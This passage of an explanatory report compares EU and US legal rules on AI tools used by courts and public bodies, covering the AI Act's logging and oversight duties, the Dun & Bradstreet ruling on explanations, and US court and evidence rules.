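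The high-risk duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include courts and public benefits, they were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

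### Duties under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a court buys a tool for drafting judgments, the software company is the provider and the court is the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out what each must do.

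The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people spot risks, track the system's performance after its sale and monitor its daily operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't specify whether a judge's drafting tool must log the passages it retrieved or its hidden instructions, although an investigator would need both.

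Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be short for a court, because an appeal can easily take longer. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

The provider must also give the deployer instructions that state the system's accuracy, describe its oversight features and, "where applicable", help users interpret its output. This could improve on current practice in legal research, where LexisNexis has cited a low internal error rate without publishing its data. But a provider could still report a misleadingly high accuracy by choosing easy test questions.

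The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules make checking possible, but Article 14, the main provision on oversight, requires people to check a particular answer only in remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt from this rule where applying it would be disproportionate under the law.

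Finally, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a benefits office might explain that the system marked a claim as ineligible and that an official agreed because the claimant's income was too high. This explanation does not necessarily include what caused the system's output.

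### Which court tools count as high-risk

Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain what this means. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and they have no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). The table summarises some of the draft's examples, which also appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

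| Tool | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including in small claims | High-risk |
| Suggests precedents from the facts of a case and explains how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches the evidence and gives references to it, without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |
| Searches and summarises published case law | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
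| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest how to resolve them |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare court documents | Not high-risk |

A law firm's research tool therefore falls outside this category, because the firm acts for a party and not for the court. None of the duties above would apply to a firm that uses Lexis+ AI or CoCounsel to prepare a brief. If a vendor sold judges a version that suggested precedents from the facts of their cases, that version would fall within the category. A court could take on a provider's duties by turning a general chatbot into a tool for drafting judgments, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

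The Default Assistant would probably be high-risk if a European court used it, because it recommends whether a filing meets each legal requirement. It also finds pages in a file, which is only a search, but the European Commission assesses the parts of a system together. A provider can't escape the rules just by requiring a judge to approve the output, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for.

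The exemption for case-law search is harder to justify. It covers tools that summarise decisions, and in Magesh and colleagues' tests Westlaw's tool sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had held. A judge who relied on such a summary could make the same mistake as one who relied on an AI-written draft. The draft guidelines also classify a tool as likely to be high-risk if it identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them, so vendors may find it hard to tell whether their tools are exempt.

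### Technical standards

The Act's wording is general, and technical standards are meant to supply the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed their first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

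The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. The other standards are still in development.

Two draft standards cover logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It has sections on choosing which events to log, protecting the logs and helping deployers monitor a system. It builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, but that neither standard was finished. A vendor designing a court tool now can use the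 drafts as a guide, but following them doesn't yet create a presumption that the tool's logs are adequate.

The public also knows little about how the standards bodies make these choices. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

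### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Another European right to an explanation, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. The leading case on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret and told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court handling the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy.

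An expert appointed by that court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a year of scores calculated with the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. A company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

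For a credit profile, the court suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For instance, an applicant might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

A company can't refuse all access just because some of the information is a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly addresses the problem of verification, since a judge can inspect material that the person can't. The ruling went against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

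The words "actually applied" make this a demanding standard, because the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, even if a different explanation would also justify it. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weights was short and easy to understand, but if it didn't describe the assessment that the phone company used, it didn't explain the refusal.

The right is narrower than Article 86 because it covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But it can still apply when a human signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An office that almost always follows an AI recommendation might face the same argument.

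### Which tools could meet the ruling

Changing one fact and running the case again comes closest to the court's suggestion. Suppose a council uses a language model to decide housing support claims, and the model refuses someone who earns €1,900 a month. The council runs the original claim 20 times and runs it another 20 times with each change below. The numbers are invented.

| Change to the claim | Refusals in 20 runs |
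|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income of €1,700 | 19 |
| Income of €1,500 | 1 |
| One more child | 18 |
| Different surname | 20 |

The council could then tell the claimant that the model would almost certainly have approved the claim with an income of €1,500 and everything else unchanged. The council would also have some evidence that the surname didn't affect the outcome.

The test finds only the influences that somebody thinks to check. Checking ten facts one at a time takes 220 runs, including 20 with the original claim. Ten facts also make 45 pairs, and testing every pair would take another 900 runs. If the claimant's income appears in both a payslip and a bank statement, the council has to change both. The test also depends on a good audit log and on the vendor keeping the model available.

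It is also unclear whether a few such comparisons would satisfy a court. The Court of Justice suggested them for profiling like the credit assessment in CK's case, which used a limited set of data. When a language model is given a whole file, almost anything in it can affect the answer, so a judge might reasonably want to know more about the procedure.

The other tools help less. Citations can show that the law supports a refusal, but not which personal data led to it. Influence scores can identify the documents that mattered, but someone would have to explain the scores in plain language. An attribution graph with thousands of features would have the same problem as a complex formula. A chain of thought is easy to read, but the council would need to test it before presenting it as the procedure the model applied.

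An ordinary program that applies a fixed income limit would meet the standard most easily. An explanation such as "You earn €1,900 and the limit is €1,600" is short and gives the actual reason for the refusal. A language model could still find the income figure in the file, as with the deadline for debt claims.

### Rules in the United States

American rules are spread across professional ethics, court procedure and particular kinds of work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits and must review its output. The amount of review depends on the tool and the task, which leaves room to weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. The opinion is advisory because the states make the binding rules for lawyers.

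California adopted a binding rule for its courts in July 2025, and it took effect that September. *Commit or Abstain?* describes the rule as requiring courts to adopt policies that address hallucinated output. Courts that allow generative AI must have such a policy, and it must tell staff to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output. But the rule covers judges only for work outside their role of deciding cases. For deciding cases, where an error could do the most harm, California has only a recommended standard.

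Two proposals would put more explicit duties on people who file documents. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. *Commit or Abstain?* listed both as proposals in October 2026.

The wording of such duties matters because many faulty citations involve real cases. In the October count of Charlotin's database, 933 matters (42%) involved a real authority that didn't support the claim it was cited for. If a duty only required lawyers to confirm that a case exists, they could meet it in seconds and still miss this error. Federal courts already require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, so the proposals would mostly spell out what that inquiry includes. Some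 people seem to need that reminder, as a federal court that October reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

California's rules for police go further in preserving evidence. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, a police report written partly or fully with AI must include a disclosure, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true, though a signature doesn't prove that the officer read the draft carefully. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio the AI worked from. A defence lawyer can then compare the recording, the draft and the final report to see where an error began.

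Rule 707, a proposed federal rule of evidence, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The judges' committee on federal rules published the proposal in August 2025, and public comments closed in February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. It wouldn't cover AI-written legal arguments, because they aren't evidence.

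Since 2016, US federal law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't qualify for this exclusion can still go on the market, but it may need to meet the Food and Drug Administration's rules for devices. The agency revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026.

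A tool that quotes the relevant treatment guideline is more likely to pass the test than one that gives only a risk score. But the test depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for the tool's advice, and many may not do so. In the experiment on false reliance described earlier, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. Citing a source could therefore make clinicians less careful, even though it helps the tool pass.

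### Checking or paperwork

Commentators disagree about whether such duties lead people to check answers or just to fill in forms. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment was largely cosmetic and mainly bought time. The Act does require many documents. A provider needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a declaration of conformity. A public body that uses a high-risk system must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator on a standard form.

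The European Commission replies that existing laws offer some protection but don't deal adequately with the particular problems of AI. Without records, someone who challenges a decision may be unable to show what the system did, and a regulator may be unable to tell whether one error was part of a pattern.

CK's case supports both sides. A court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. The company added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act because it thought the company had met its duty. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years later, she was still in court and still had no explanation. On the other hand, the ruling now binds every company in the EU that makes such decisions, and most of them will know that they can't just send a formula or cite a trade secret.

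Another criticism comes from *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, which argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with the Act when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. The paper proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when someone reviewed the output, what they corrected and who made the final decision. It illustrates this with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot.

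These records would help show who was responsible for a mistake. They might not make reviewers check more carefully, because a reviewer can still click "approved" without reading anything. The paper's two illustrations don't test whether the records improve checking.

The AI Act's high-risk duties can't have produced any results yet, so the evidence is indirect. In Vasconcelos's experiments, easier checking and a bonus both reduced overreliance. This suggests that rules that make checking easier or penalize careless approval are more promising than rules that only tell people to be aware of automation bias. An accuracy figure in the instructions or a link to the right page may reduce overreliance more than another signed form would.

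Regulators could measure the effect directly by planting errors. Suppose a court adds 50 files with known defects to its reviewers' normal work without identifying them, and holds back the results until a supervisor has checked them. If the reviewers approve 40 of the defective files, the court has a serious problem even if its logs contain a signature for every one, whereas if they catch 45, the oversight is working reasonably well for that kind of defect. The AI Act doesn't expressly require such a test, but a court could start running one before December 2027.
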